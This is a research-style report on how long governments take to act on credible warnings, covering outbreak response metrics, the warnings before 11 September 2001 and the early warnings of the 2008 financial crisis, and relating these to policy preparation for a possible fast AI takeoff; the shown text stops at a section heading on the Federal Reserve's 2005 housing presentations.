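# How long governments take to act on credible warnings: past crises and the case of an AI takeoff

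## How to measure the time from warning to action

Government response time is the interval between a warning of danger and the government's measures against it. The same response looks fast when measured from the disaster but slow when measured from the first warning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, in the 2008 financial crisis and in the first months of COVID-19, governments started a war, committed hundreds of billions of dollars to rescuing banks and ordered whole populations to stay at home, each time within days or weeks once the danger was plain. Investigators later found warnings in the records from weeks, months or years earlier.

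How long governments take to act on warnings matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI progress could speed up so sharply that a few months' delay would leave them no time to steer events. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such a speed-up would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. If governments generally need months to act on a warning, they would act too late. If they need only days once the danger is undeniable, the outcome would depend mostly on whether it becomes undeniable early enough.

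### What an AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It counts as fast if it takes months or less. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next systems, which then do that research better and faster. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the computers of one such company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

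Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, keeps its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. Estimates from past AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9, though the data are limited. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace (a speed-up factor of ten) within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Progress could be slower than this because experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached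 the threshold for such an acceleration but are probably approaching it.

People who disagree about how long a takeoff would last are often measuring between different points. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic 2014 definition, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. She finds both terms slippery and prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year. On her account, even a "slow" takeoff transforms the world within years, while many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Tom Davidson, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it can automate all of them. The researcher Paul Christiano uses economic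 output instead. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. These definitions give different lengths for the same events, and the length of a government's delay likewise depends on the start and end dates chosen.

### The terms and the formula

A warning is credible if it comes from a source with relevant knowledge, is specific enough to act on, and reaches someone with the power to act.

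Suppose a government owns an old dam. A warning from an engineer who has inspected the dam passes the knowledge test, but one from a neighbour who has a bad feeling about it does not. The test does not require engineers to agree, since they often do so only when the danger is obvious. The warning's content must also be specific enough for a minister to act on, such as "drain this dam before the autumn rains" rather than "old dams are dangerous". Most real warnings fall between these examples, and reasonable people will disagree about which ones count.

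Delivery is easy to overlook, because a memo in an archive looks the same whether or not a minister ever saw it. Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, point out that reporting an outbreak takes both ability and willingness, and that officials may hold back for fear of damage to trade and tourism. The time a warning takes to reach decision-makers is a real loss, but it should be counted separately from their reaction time, because they cannot react to a warning they have not received.

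All three tests apply to the moment when the warning arrives, regardless of what happens later. A false alarm, meaning a warning that no disaster followed, still counts as credible if it looked credible at the time.

Decisive action is the first government measure large enough to change the course of the crisis. Meetings, statements, advisories and minor laws do not count. This definition requires more judgment than that of a credible warning, because nobody can observe how the crisis would have gone without the measure.

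Between warning and action there is usually a trigger, the event or evidence that makes the danger undeniable to those in power. It splits the delay in two:

**total delay = waiting time + reaction time**

Waiting time runs from the credible warning to the trigger, and reaction time runs from the trigger to decisive action. The two are measured separately because they can differ greatly within one crisis. Waiting time reflects how a government treats a danger it can still dismiss, while reaction time reflects how quickly it acts once it no longer can. If a government acts on the warning alone, there is no trigger, so only the total delay from warning to action is measured.

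### Choosing the start and the end

In the case of the dam, say that an engineer writes to the minister on 1 May that dams of this design weaken with age and need inspection. On 1 March of the next year the government's own dam authority rates the dam unsafe. On 20 August inspectors tell the minister that a crack is widening and that the next heavy rain could break the wall. It breaks on 10 September. The cabinet decides on 12 September to drain every other dam of the same design, parliament passes the necessary law on 20 September, and the draining begins on 1 October. The total delay, in days, is then any of the following:

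| Clock starts at | Decision | Law | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert alarm (1 May, year before) | 499 | 507 | 518 |
| First official assessment (1 March) | 195 | 203 | 214 |
| First warning of a specific, near danger (20 August) | 23 | 31 | 42 |

All the figures in the table are correct. The choice of start date changes the result by up to 476 days, compared with at most 19 for the choice of end date. The start date will matter far more than the end date wherever the waiting time is much longer than the reaction time.

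Measuring from the first expert alarm covers the whole period in which someone knew of the danger and prevention was cheap. But early alarms tend to be general, and a government receives many of them about many dangers, so this starting date can make officials look negligent for not acting on a warning that resembled many others.

An official assessment is harder to dismiss, because the government's own experts have accepted the danger. But measuring from the assessment lets the government decide when the count starts. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, for example, most countries have agreed to report a possible international health event within 24 hours of determining that one exists, so a state that takes three weeks to make that determination can still report on time.

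Measuring from the first warning of a specific, near danger is fairest to the people who had to decide, since only such a warning clearly justifies drastic and expensive action. But it leaves out the earlier years in which modest action would have been enough.

Choosing the end point raises similar questions. A decision shows when political leaders made up their minds, and the minutes usually give the date, but leaders can reverse a decision or fail to carry it out. Laws have exact public dates and bind people, yet some of the largest emergency actions need no new law. Execution comes closest to the effect that defines decisive action, but its date is often unclear, and the time to execution combines leaders' hesitation with administrative delay. One World Health Organization (WHO) measure for outbreaks counts the time until a vaccination campaign starts. That date is clear and close to the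 effect, but the measure leaves out every outbreak that had no vaccination campaign.

*To lockdown or not to lockdown* (Secco and Conte, 2022), which compares the 2020 lockdowns of five European countries, shows how much such choices can change the measured delay. Its sources sometimes disagreed on dates, perhaps because some recorded the decision and others the day it took effect, and "nationwide lockdown" meant something slightly different in each country. Germany recorded its first local infection on 27 January, in a Bavarian cluster of about 15 people that stayed under control for weeks. The wider outbreak came only at the end of February, and the national lockdown began on 22 March. The delay is 55 days counted from the first local case, but about three weeks counted from the wider outbreak. Neither starting point is strictly a warning, but the choice of a warning date affects the delay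 in the same way.

It is sensible to report the delay as a range, with one figure for each defensible start date. A single figure hides the differences in what each start date measures, and it makes readers more likely to argue about the date than the delay. A conclusion that holds for every start date is also much safer than one that depends on a particular memo. One end date is usually enough, with a second added when a government carried out its decision more than a few days after making it.

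### A working example: the 7-1-7 target

Public-health agencies solved this problem for outbreaks by fixing the rules beforehand. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target. Under the target, health services should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. The WHO uses the target as an indicator in its programme of work for 2025–2028, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Alliance, a partnership that helps governments apply the target, reports in *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) that half the world's countries have adopted it or are moving towards it.

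The definitions leave little room for argument. For a disease that is new to an area, emergence is the day on which the first known patient felt symptoms. For one that is always present, it is the day on which cases rise above the usual rate by an amount that officials set in advance. Detection is the first record of the event in any system, and notification is its first report to an authority responsible for action. The response is complete on the day of the last of seven steps:

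- starting an investigation
- analysing the spread and the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- starting treatment and infection control in health facilities
- starting countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up coordination

The 7-1-7 Alliance also has rules for difficult cases. If several levels of government must be notified of an event, the earliest notification counts. The detection date stays the same even if the doctor suspected the wrong disease.

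In the formula's terms, notification corresponds roughly to the credible warning, so the last interval is the closest measure of the total delay. Detection happens before the authorities have a warning to act on. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* (2026) gives a single case, a 2025 whooping cough outbreak in Tafea Province, Vanuatu. Detection took 26 days and notification 1 day. The authorities then took 24 days to complete the early response, 51 days after the outbreak began.

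*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. National teams have since applied it in Cambodia (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*), Liberia (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*) and Thailand (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*). The percentages are the shares of events that met each target.

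| Study | Events | Detection | Notification | Response | All three | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% | 8 days |
| Mom and colleagues, Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% | 1 day |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia, 2024–25 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% | 7 days |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% | 2 days |

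The typical response takes about a week or less from the warning, but a few take far longer, up to 72 days in the five-country study, 101 in Cambodia and 129 in Liberia. In Cambodia the weakest step was detection, but elsewhere authorities often learn of an outbreak quickly and respond slowly. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) reports that only 39% of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases in 12 countries met the response target. Another analysis in the series found that, of 52 cholera outbreaks, 90% met the target for detection, 94% for notification and 62% for response.

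These figures deserve some caution. In the five-country study, officials chose the events and assessed their own performance. Where the date of a response step was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which can only make the response look faster. Thailand's data covered every infectious-disease event that met its national criteria, which is a much better design, but only 827 of the 1,435 events had complete dates. Half of those 827 met the full target. If every event with a missing date had failed, the share would be 29%. The true share is probably between the two. The missing dates do not look random, because hotels, where performance was worst, also had the fewest recorded response dates.

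More importantly, the table seems closer to a best case than to a forecast of how governments behave in a great crisis. Outbreaks are frequent, most of these were small (two-thirds of the Thai events were individual cases), and the early steps are cheap and familiar. Governments responded in days, but their officials knew in advance what counted as an alarm and who had to respond.

### Where measurements go wrong

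The most common error is to pick the start date after seeing the outcome. Once a dam has broken, anyone can search the files for the earliest letter about it and will probably find one, because ministries receive letters about many dams, including those that hold. Studying only the warnings that disasters followed is called selection on the outcome, and it distorts estimates of how governments usually respond. Researchers can at least decide what counts as a credible warning before they open the archive. Outbreak surveillance sets such rules in advance. In Liberia, a single suspected case of Lassa fever raises an alert, while acute bloody diarrhoea requires five. The Thai data also include false alarms. Among the events that officials reported late were 19 suspected cases of MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, and one of Lassa fever, and all 20 tested negative in the laboratory.

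Another error is to count an advisory, or a first small step, as the action. Bochner and colleagues found that authorities began some response within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completed all the early steps within a week in only 49%. Measuring only to the first step would make the system look much faster. However, a rule against counting statements can exclude some that changed behaviour. Secco and Conte include Angela Merkel's press conferences of 11 and 18 March 2020 among their key dates for Germany because they strongly affected how people behaved, days before the lockdown. Where there is good evidence that a statement changed behaviour on that scale, its date should be recorded alongside that of the formal measure.

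Some crises have no single trigger. The 2008 financial crisis built up over more than a year, so choosing one bank failure as the trigger determines both the waiting time and the reaction time. An analyst can do better by dividing such a crisis into several steps, each with its own trigger and reaction time, or by defining the trigger as the crossing of a preset threshold, as the 7-1-7 rules do for diseases that are always present. An AI takeoff could well be such a crisis. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing. They propose that companies report indicators such as the share of research contributions that AI produces. A threshold on such an indicator could serve as a trigger, provided governments agree on it before anyone crosses it.

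## Terrorism warnings before 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist terrorist organisation, hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania as its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Few crises have such a clear trigger, so the waiting time depends almost entirely on which warning starts the clock. An official inquiry later described many of the secret warnings in detail, and five of them give these figures:

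| Warning | Main recipient | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, July 1995 | Senior officials | about 6 years |
| Presidential brief on hijacking, 4 December 1998 | President Clinton | 1,012 days |
| Richard Clarke's memo, 25 January 2001 | National Security Advisor Rice | 229 days |
| Richard Clarke's note, 28 June 2001 | National Security Advisor Rice | 75 days |
| Presidential brief, 6 August 2001 | President Bush | 36 days |

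### The early warnings

In a July 1995 joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks on American soil and expected the danger to grow over several years. They listed likely targets, including the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, calls the estimate an excellent summary of what anyone knew at the time. But the agencies identified loose, shifting groups as the main danger and gave no date, so their warning could justify only general precautions, such as better airport screening.

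The agencies did little to make the warning more specific. In 1996 and 1997 they learned that bin Laden ran his own organisation and chose his own targets, but they left this out of their 1997 update, which contained three sentences about him and none about al Qaeda. They completed no further estimate on terrorism before the attacks. A commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore criticised lax passenger screening, but it concentrated on bombs in aircraft and did not mention suicide hijackings.

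In December 1998, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave the president a much more specific warning. Its President's Daily Brief item *Bin Ladin Preparing to Hijack US Aircraft and Other Attacks* (1998) reported that bin Laden and his allies might hijack an American airliner to free Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in a US prison. One source said they might do so before 20 December, and that two members of the team had already evaded security checks in a trial run at a New York airport.

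That same day, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, convened officials from several agencies, and they agreed to put New York's airports on maximum security from that weekend. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered stricter passenger screening four days after the brief, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then found nothing to support the report, and the alert ended on 31 January 1999.

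By the definitions used here, this warning looked credible and the government responded within four days. The warning later came to look like a false alarm. The plot also differed from the later one, since the hijackers in the brief wanted to trade hostages for prisoners. The 1,012 days are therefore how long the government went without turning a temporary alert into permanent airport security.

By the time George W. Bush became president in January 2001, al Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa and a warship, the USS *Cole*, in Yemen. Clarke, who kept his post under Bush, sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security advisor, five days after the inauguration. His main request was for an urgent review of al Qaeda by the "principals", the cabinet-level officials who handle national security (National Security Archive, *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified*,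 2005). Clarke wanted them to decide whether al Qaeda was a first-order threat, whether to help its opponents in Afghanistan, and how to respond to the attack on the *Cole*.

Rice did not reply to the memo directly. The principals met often on Russia and the Middle East, but according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) they held no meeting on al Qaeda until 4 September, 222 days after the memo. In the meantime their deputies worked on a strategy, discussing Clarke's proposals in March and April. A draft presidential directive circulated on 7 June, and the principals approved it on 4 September with little discussion. On 10 September the deputies agreed on a plan to put pressure on the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden, and to topple its leaders if necessary. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later said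 the administration had not moved fast enough, while Stephen Hadley, Rice's deputy, said it had moved as fast as it could.

The 229 days are a fair measure of how slowly the policy moved, but a faster decision probably would not have prevented the attacks. Clarke was asking for a long campaign, and Rice expected the final strategy to take about three years to work. Clarke conceded that his advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the administration had adopted it at once.

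### The summer of 2001

In the spring of 2001 reports of planned attacks became more frequent than at any time since the end of 1999, and they increased further in June and July. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later said that "the system was blinking red". According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, one report at the time warned of something "very, very, very, very" big. On 28 June Clarke wrote to Rice that signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo". He and analysts at four agencies expected one or more major attacks in July. Clarke's note gave an approximate date, which turned out to be wrong, but no place or method.

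The government had begun to act abroad before that note. On 21 June the US command for the Middle East put its troops in six countries on the highest alert. The navy's Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the United States closed its embassy in Yemen. Emergency response teams stood ready to fly out at four hours' notice. The CIA pressed foreign governments to break up al Qaeda cells, and disruption operations involving 20 countries followed. Foreign police and intelligence services detained several suspects and may have prevented attacks on two or three US embassies.

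At home, agencies mostly relayed warnings. On 2 July the FBI asked police and federal agencies to "exercise extreme vigilance", but suggested no specific steps. On 5 July Clarke's group briefed officials from the immigration and customs services, the FAA, the Coast Guard and others. Those present remember being told not to share the threat information, although a White House official recalls asking them to do what they could with it. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary for field offices but never received one. Two weeks later the acting head of the FBI told his field offices to keep evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for plots. Between May and September the FAA gave airlines 27 special security briefings, of which two covered hijackings overseas and none covered suicide hijackings. It introduced no new security measures.

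The main reason for this difference was that most of the reporting pointed overseas. It came largely from the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which collected intelligence only abroad. Domestic intelligence was the FBI's job, but its agents worked on criminal cases and seldom wrote reports that other agencies could use. Domestic warnings were therefore scarce partly because of where the government was looking. Al Qaeda's best-known attacks had also taken place abroad, and when a report named no location, officials presumed that the next attack would be abroad too. In May, however, an anonymous caller told a US embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack in the United States, but agencies could not corroborate the call. In June the CIA reported that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, later known as the planner of the September 11 attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States,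 but nobody connected this report with other information about him.

Agencies that worked abroad had also dealt with such threats before and had what one of Clarke's staff called a "playbook". The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one. The 9/11 Commission concludes that neither group was looking for foreigners who came to the United States to carry out an attack, as the hijackers did. Foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks overseas, while domestic agencies waited for signs of terrorists already settled in the country.

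### The August brief and the late leads

By late July the surge in reports had stopped. Clarke told Rice that al Qaeda seemed to have postponed an attack by a few months, and he urged her to keep readiness high. President Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats concerned the United States itself. The CIA answered on 6 August with an item in the President's Daily Brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

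Bush told the 9/11 Commission that the brief was historical. Two of the CIA analysts who worked on it disagreed, and had meant to convey that the danger was current and serious. The text supports both views. Most of it describes bin Laden's statements and plans from 1997 to 1999, and the CIA said it had been unable to confirm an old report of a plan to hijack an aircraft. But the analysts also wrote that the FBI had since noticed suspicious behaviour that could point to a planned hijacking or other attack, and that someone had recently been watching federal buildings in New York. They gave no date, specific target or names of people to arrest.

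"Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the president's daily brief of 6 August 2001, also said that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden, which Bush found heartening. The CIA had simply repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody in the White House checked what the investigations involved. Bush said later that if his advisers had told him of a terrorist cell in the country, they would have acted against it. Neither Clarke's group nor the National Security Council met in response to the brief, and the 9/11 Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed the threat of an attack inside the country again before 11 September.

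Some lower-ranking officials had much more specific information. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747. The agent on the case suspected that he was planning a hijacking. Tenet heard about the arrest on 23 August, in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he saw no link to al Qaeda and left the matter to the FBI.

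The delay was even longer for two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa, and a cable in March reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. An FBI analyst working at the CIA found that cable on 21 August 2001, 17 months later. Both men were on a watchlist within three days, but they were already in the country. FBI headquarters marked the search as routine, which allowed 30 days, and the New York office gave it to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September, he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

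Of this information, only Tenet's briefing passes the delivery test for a credible warning, because the rest did not reach anyone who could have mobilised the government. Senior officials had urgent but vague warnings, and the junior officials who had names and places did not know how alarmed their leaders were.

### The millennium alert of December 1999

Less than two years earlier, the same agencies had mobilised within days. On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence intercepted a phone call in which an ally of bin Laden said the time for training was over. Jordanian police arrested 16 people who had planned to attack a hotel and places popular with tourists, and Jordan informed Washington. The CIA thought the plot was probably one of a series planned for the new year. On 8 December, eight days after the call, the principals ordered plans to disrupt the other attacks. Operations against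 suspected terrorists followed in eight countries.

On 14 December customs inspectors at a ferry port in Washington State stopped Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian with a car full of explosives. He had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. The FBI then requested an unprecedented number of special wiretaps, and Clarke's group met daily. Local police departments and airport managers received intelligence they had never seen before.

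The greatest difference from 2001 was that officials had suspects in custody. Two of the people arrested in Jordan were US citizens, and Ressam had associates on both sides of the Canadian border, so nobody could assume that the danger lay only abroad. The arrests were also public, and Ressam's dominated television news for a week. Worried citizens flooded FBI offices with calls. Many people were already nervous because they feared computers would fail at the start of 2000. According to the 9/11 Commission, the shared information about the threat mattered at least as much as the computer scare. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, almost everything about the threat was secret.

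The FBI also shared more information within the government during the alert. It normally said little about open cases, but its officials now briefed cabinet members in person, and Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security advisor, found that they could hardly withhold information in that setting. The FBI returned to its old practice afterwards. A known date probably helped as well, because agencies can sustain a maximum effort more easily for a few weeks than indefinitely.

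In the formula's terms, the arrests were a trigger that killed nobody and made the danger undeniable while there was still time to act. However, the alert was less effective than its speed suggests. The inspector who sent Ressam for a closer check credited her training and experience, and the 9/11 Commission found that the national alert apparently played no part in his arrest. On 3 January 2000 al Qaeda tried to blow up a US warship in Yemen and failed only because its boat, overloaded with explosives, sank. US officials did not learn of the attempt at the time. That month the CIA also lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok, and they flew to Los Angeles.

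The urgency soon faded. In March 2000 the principals agreed to tighten border controls and immigration enforcement, but the changes were only beginning 18 months later.

### Four failures, and the officials' reply

The 9/11 Commission groups the government's failures before the attacks under imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The failure of imagination was that people had thought of the danger but had not worked out what followed from it. In 1999 FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might try, but judged it unlikely because the hijackers would have no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. The Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The inquiry believes such an analysis would soon have shown that they needed a pilot willing to die, which would have made flight schools an obvious place to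 watch. Even Clarke, in a last appeal to Rice on 4 September, asked officials to imagine hundreds of Americans dead, when the attacks went on to kill thousands.

The US government's response to al Qaeda was too limited for the threat. Before the attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Officials under Presidents Clinton and Bush considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable, and there is no sign that Clinton's advisers offered him the intermediate option of stationing special forces there or nearby.

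Capabilities were weakest at home. The FBI could not combine what its agents knew, and the air defences were directed at aircraft coming from overseas. As for management, Tenet wrote in a memo in December 1998 that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for other agencies.

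Officials could reply that no warning named the place, date and method of the attacks. The inquiry largely accepts this. It found few specifics in that summer's threat reports and could not say for certain that they concerned this plot. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, "probably hundreds of thousands". The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote of Pearl Harbor that the relevant signals are much easier to pick out after the event.

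This is a good answer to the charge that Bush could have stopped the plot based on the August brief, since that evidence would have made it very hard to justify grounding the country's airlines, let alone starting a war. It is a weaker defence of doing so little at home. Commanders abroad put their troops on the highest alert even though many of their reports were also vague. Officials could also have taken several useful precautions without knowing the date or target, such as strengthening cockpit doors, expanding no-fly lists and searching suspicious passengers more closely.

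Such measures might not have prevented the attacks. A larger search might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were using their real names, but the 9/11 Commission thinks the investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. It also thinks that putting the two men on a watchlist earlier would not have been enough by itself, since al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country.

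### From the attacks to the response

After the attacks the government took these measures, with the time counted from the first crash at 8:46 in the morning:

| Measure | Date | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide stop on take-offs | 11 September, 9:25 | just under 40 minutes |
| Order for all aircraft to land | 11 September, after 9:42 | about an hour |
| President's orders to prepare for war | 17 September | 6 days |
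| Authorisation of military force signed | 18 September | 7 days |
| First strikes on Afghanistan | 7 October | 26 days |
| Patriot Act signed | 26 October | 45 days |
| Aviation security law signed | 19 November | 69 days |

The fastest decisions on 11 September came from people who did not wait for approval. According to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, a manager at the FAA's command centre asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs. While executives discussed it, the centre gave the order itself. After learning that a plane had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the centre's operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

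Military measures required more approvals and came too late. The air defence sector covering New York and Washington learned of the first hijacking nine minutes before the plane crashed, the longest notice it had for any of the four. Permission to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the sector at 10:31 a.m., 28 minutes after the last plane crashed.

The grounding protected against further hijackings that day, but it could not affect al Qaeda itself. If the crisis is the wider threat from al Qaeda, decisive action began with the strikes on Afghanistan, which makes the reaction time 26 days. Congress authorised force within three days, but military preparations took longer. The 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* (2004) reports that the military had no ready-made plan to eliminate al Qaeda in Afghanistan, and that Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, warned on the first evening that major strikes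 could take up to 60 days to assemble. The military shortened this by building on options it had been developing since 1998. On the evening of the attacks, the deputies also returned to their unfinished directive, which became the first annex of the new strategy.

Diplomacy sped up just as sharply. For years American envoys had failed to persuade Pakistan, the Taliban's main supporter, to turn against bin Laden. In June Clarke had argued that Washington should make the same demands of Pakistan before an attack that it would certainly make after one. On 13 September Armitage presented seven demands, including the use of Pakistan's airspace and an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban. Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, accepted all of them that day.

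Acting quickly also caused harm. The authorities detained 768 foreigners on immigration charges while they followed up leads, and clearing a detainee of links to terrorism took about 80 days on average. The Justice Department's inspector general found significant problems in the detainees' treatment. When the inquiry asked how the detentions had helped counterterrorism, the department cited six of the detainees.

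Domestic security changed more slowly than foreign policy. The Patriot Act, which made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, became law 45 days after the attacks. The aviation security law, which put the federal government in charge of screening passengers, became law after 69 days.

Measured to 7 October, the total delay is 62 days from the August brief, 101 from Clarke's June note, 255 from his January memo, 1,038 from the hijacking brief and more than six years from the 1995 estimate. Waiting accounts for 58% of the shortest delay and about 99% of the longest.

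## Housing and mortgage warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis has no trigger as clear as the attacks of 11 September. American house prices peaked in the spring of 2006, banks largely stopped lending to each other in August 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Officials had received warnings since about 2000. Most were about dishonest lending or overpriced houses, and very few people predicted that the financial system itself would fail.

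### How risky mortgages became a banking crisis

In the early 2000s, low interest rates and easy credit pushed up house prices, and lenders made more subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit records or small deposits. Many lenders immediately sold these loans to banks, so they lost little if the borrowers stopped paying. The banks bundled thousands of the loans into securities for investors around the world. While prices rose, few loans went bad, because a borrower in trouble could sell the house or borrow more against it. When prices fell, defaults increased and the securities lost value. The banks had kept many of these securities and had bought them largely with borrowed money. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that by one measure the largest investment banks had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3%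 in asset values could ruin them. They also had to renew much of their borrowing every night. Since nobody could tell which financial firms held the losses, their creditors stopped renewing loans even to firms that might have been sound.

### Warnings about abusive lending and fraud

Edward Gramlich was a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, from 1997 to 2005. Around 2000, he proposed to Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, that the Fed send examiners into consumer lenders belonging to the banking groups it regulated, according to an interview quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Greenspan Opposed Greater Oversight* (2007). Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich, who lacked support on the board, dropped it. His proposal meets all three tests for a credible warning because he chaired the Fed's committee on consumer affairs, asked for a specific measure, and took it to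 the person best placed to order it.

However, the danger he described was to borrowers. As late as May 2004, Gramlich (2004), in *Subprime Mortgage Lending*, called such lending "probably a strong positive" overall, because nearly 9 million more households owned their homes than in 1994. Annual subprime lending had grown almost tenfold in that time, to $332 billion. Just over 7% of subprime loans were in foreclosure or more than 90 days overdue, compared with about 1% of ordinary mortgages. He called such figures "important warning flags" but saw no major upward trend in them. In January 2005 he came closer to the eventual problem, telling reporters that the brokers who arranged subprime loans might have too little incentive to check the loans properly (Morse (2005), in *Fed Gov Complains About Subprime Brokers*).

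On 17 September 2004 Chris Swecker, the FBI's head of criminal investigations, publicly warned that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic". Lenders had reported more than 12,100 suspicious cases in the first nine months of that year, compared with 4,220 in 2001, and the FBI had 533 open investigations, up from 102, according to CBS News' *FBI: Mortgage Fraud Rampant* (2004). Swecker thought the FBI could prevent a problem on the scale of the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders in the 1980s. That crisis cost taxpayers $132 billion, according to a news report quoted in Credit Writedowns' *FBI warns of mortgage fraud 'epidemic'* (2010).

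Swecker and his colleagues then asked for more resources but ended up with fewer. By 2007 only about 100 agents were working on mortgage fraud, compared with about 1,000 on bank fraud during the savings and loan crisis (Los Angeles Times' *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*, 2008). One reason was that the FBI was moving hundreds of agents from criminal work to counterterrorism after the September 11 attacks. The Justice Department later defended its record in written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), citing a 2005 operation that produced 156 indictments in cases with losses of more than $600 million. But the FBI did not give mortgage fraud its own case category until 2007, which must have made it hard to see how much effort was going into the problem.

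In its *Letter to the Editor Regarding the Mortgage Crisis* (2008), the FBI rejected the suggestion that more arrests could have prevented the crisis. This seems right, because many of the loans that failed were legal, and prosecutors could not have stopped banks from buying them with borrowed money. The FBI had predicted large losses from crime, which is much narrower than predicting a banking collapse.

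### The Federal Reserve's housing presentations of June 2005

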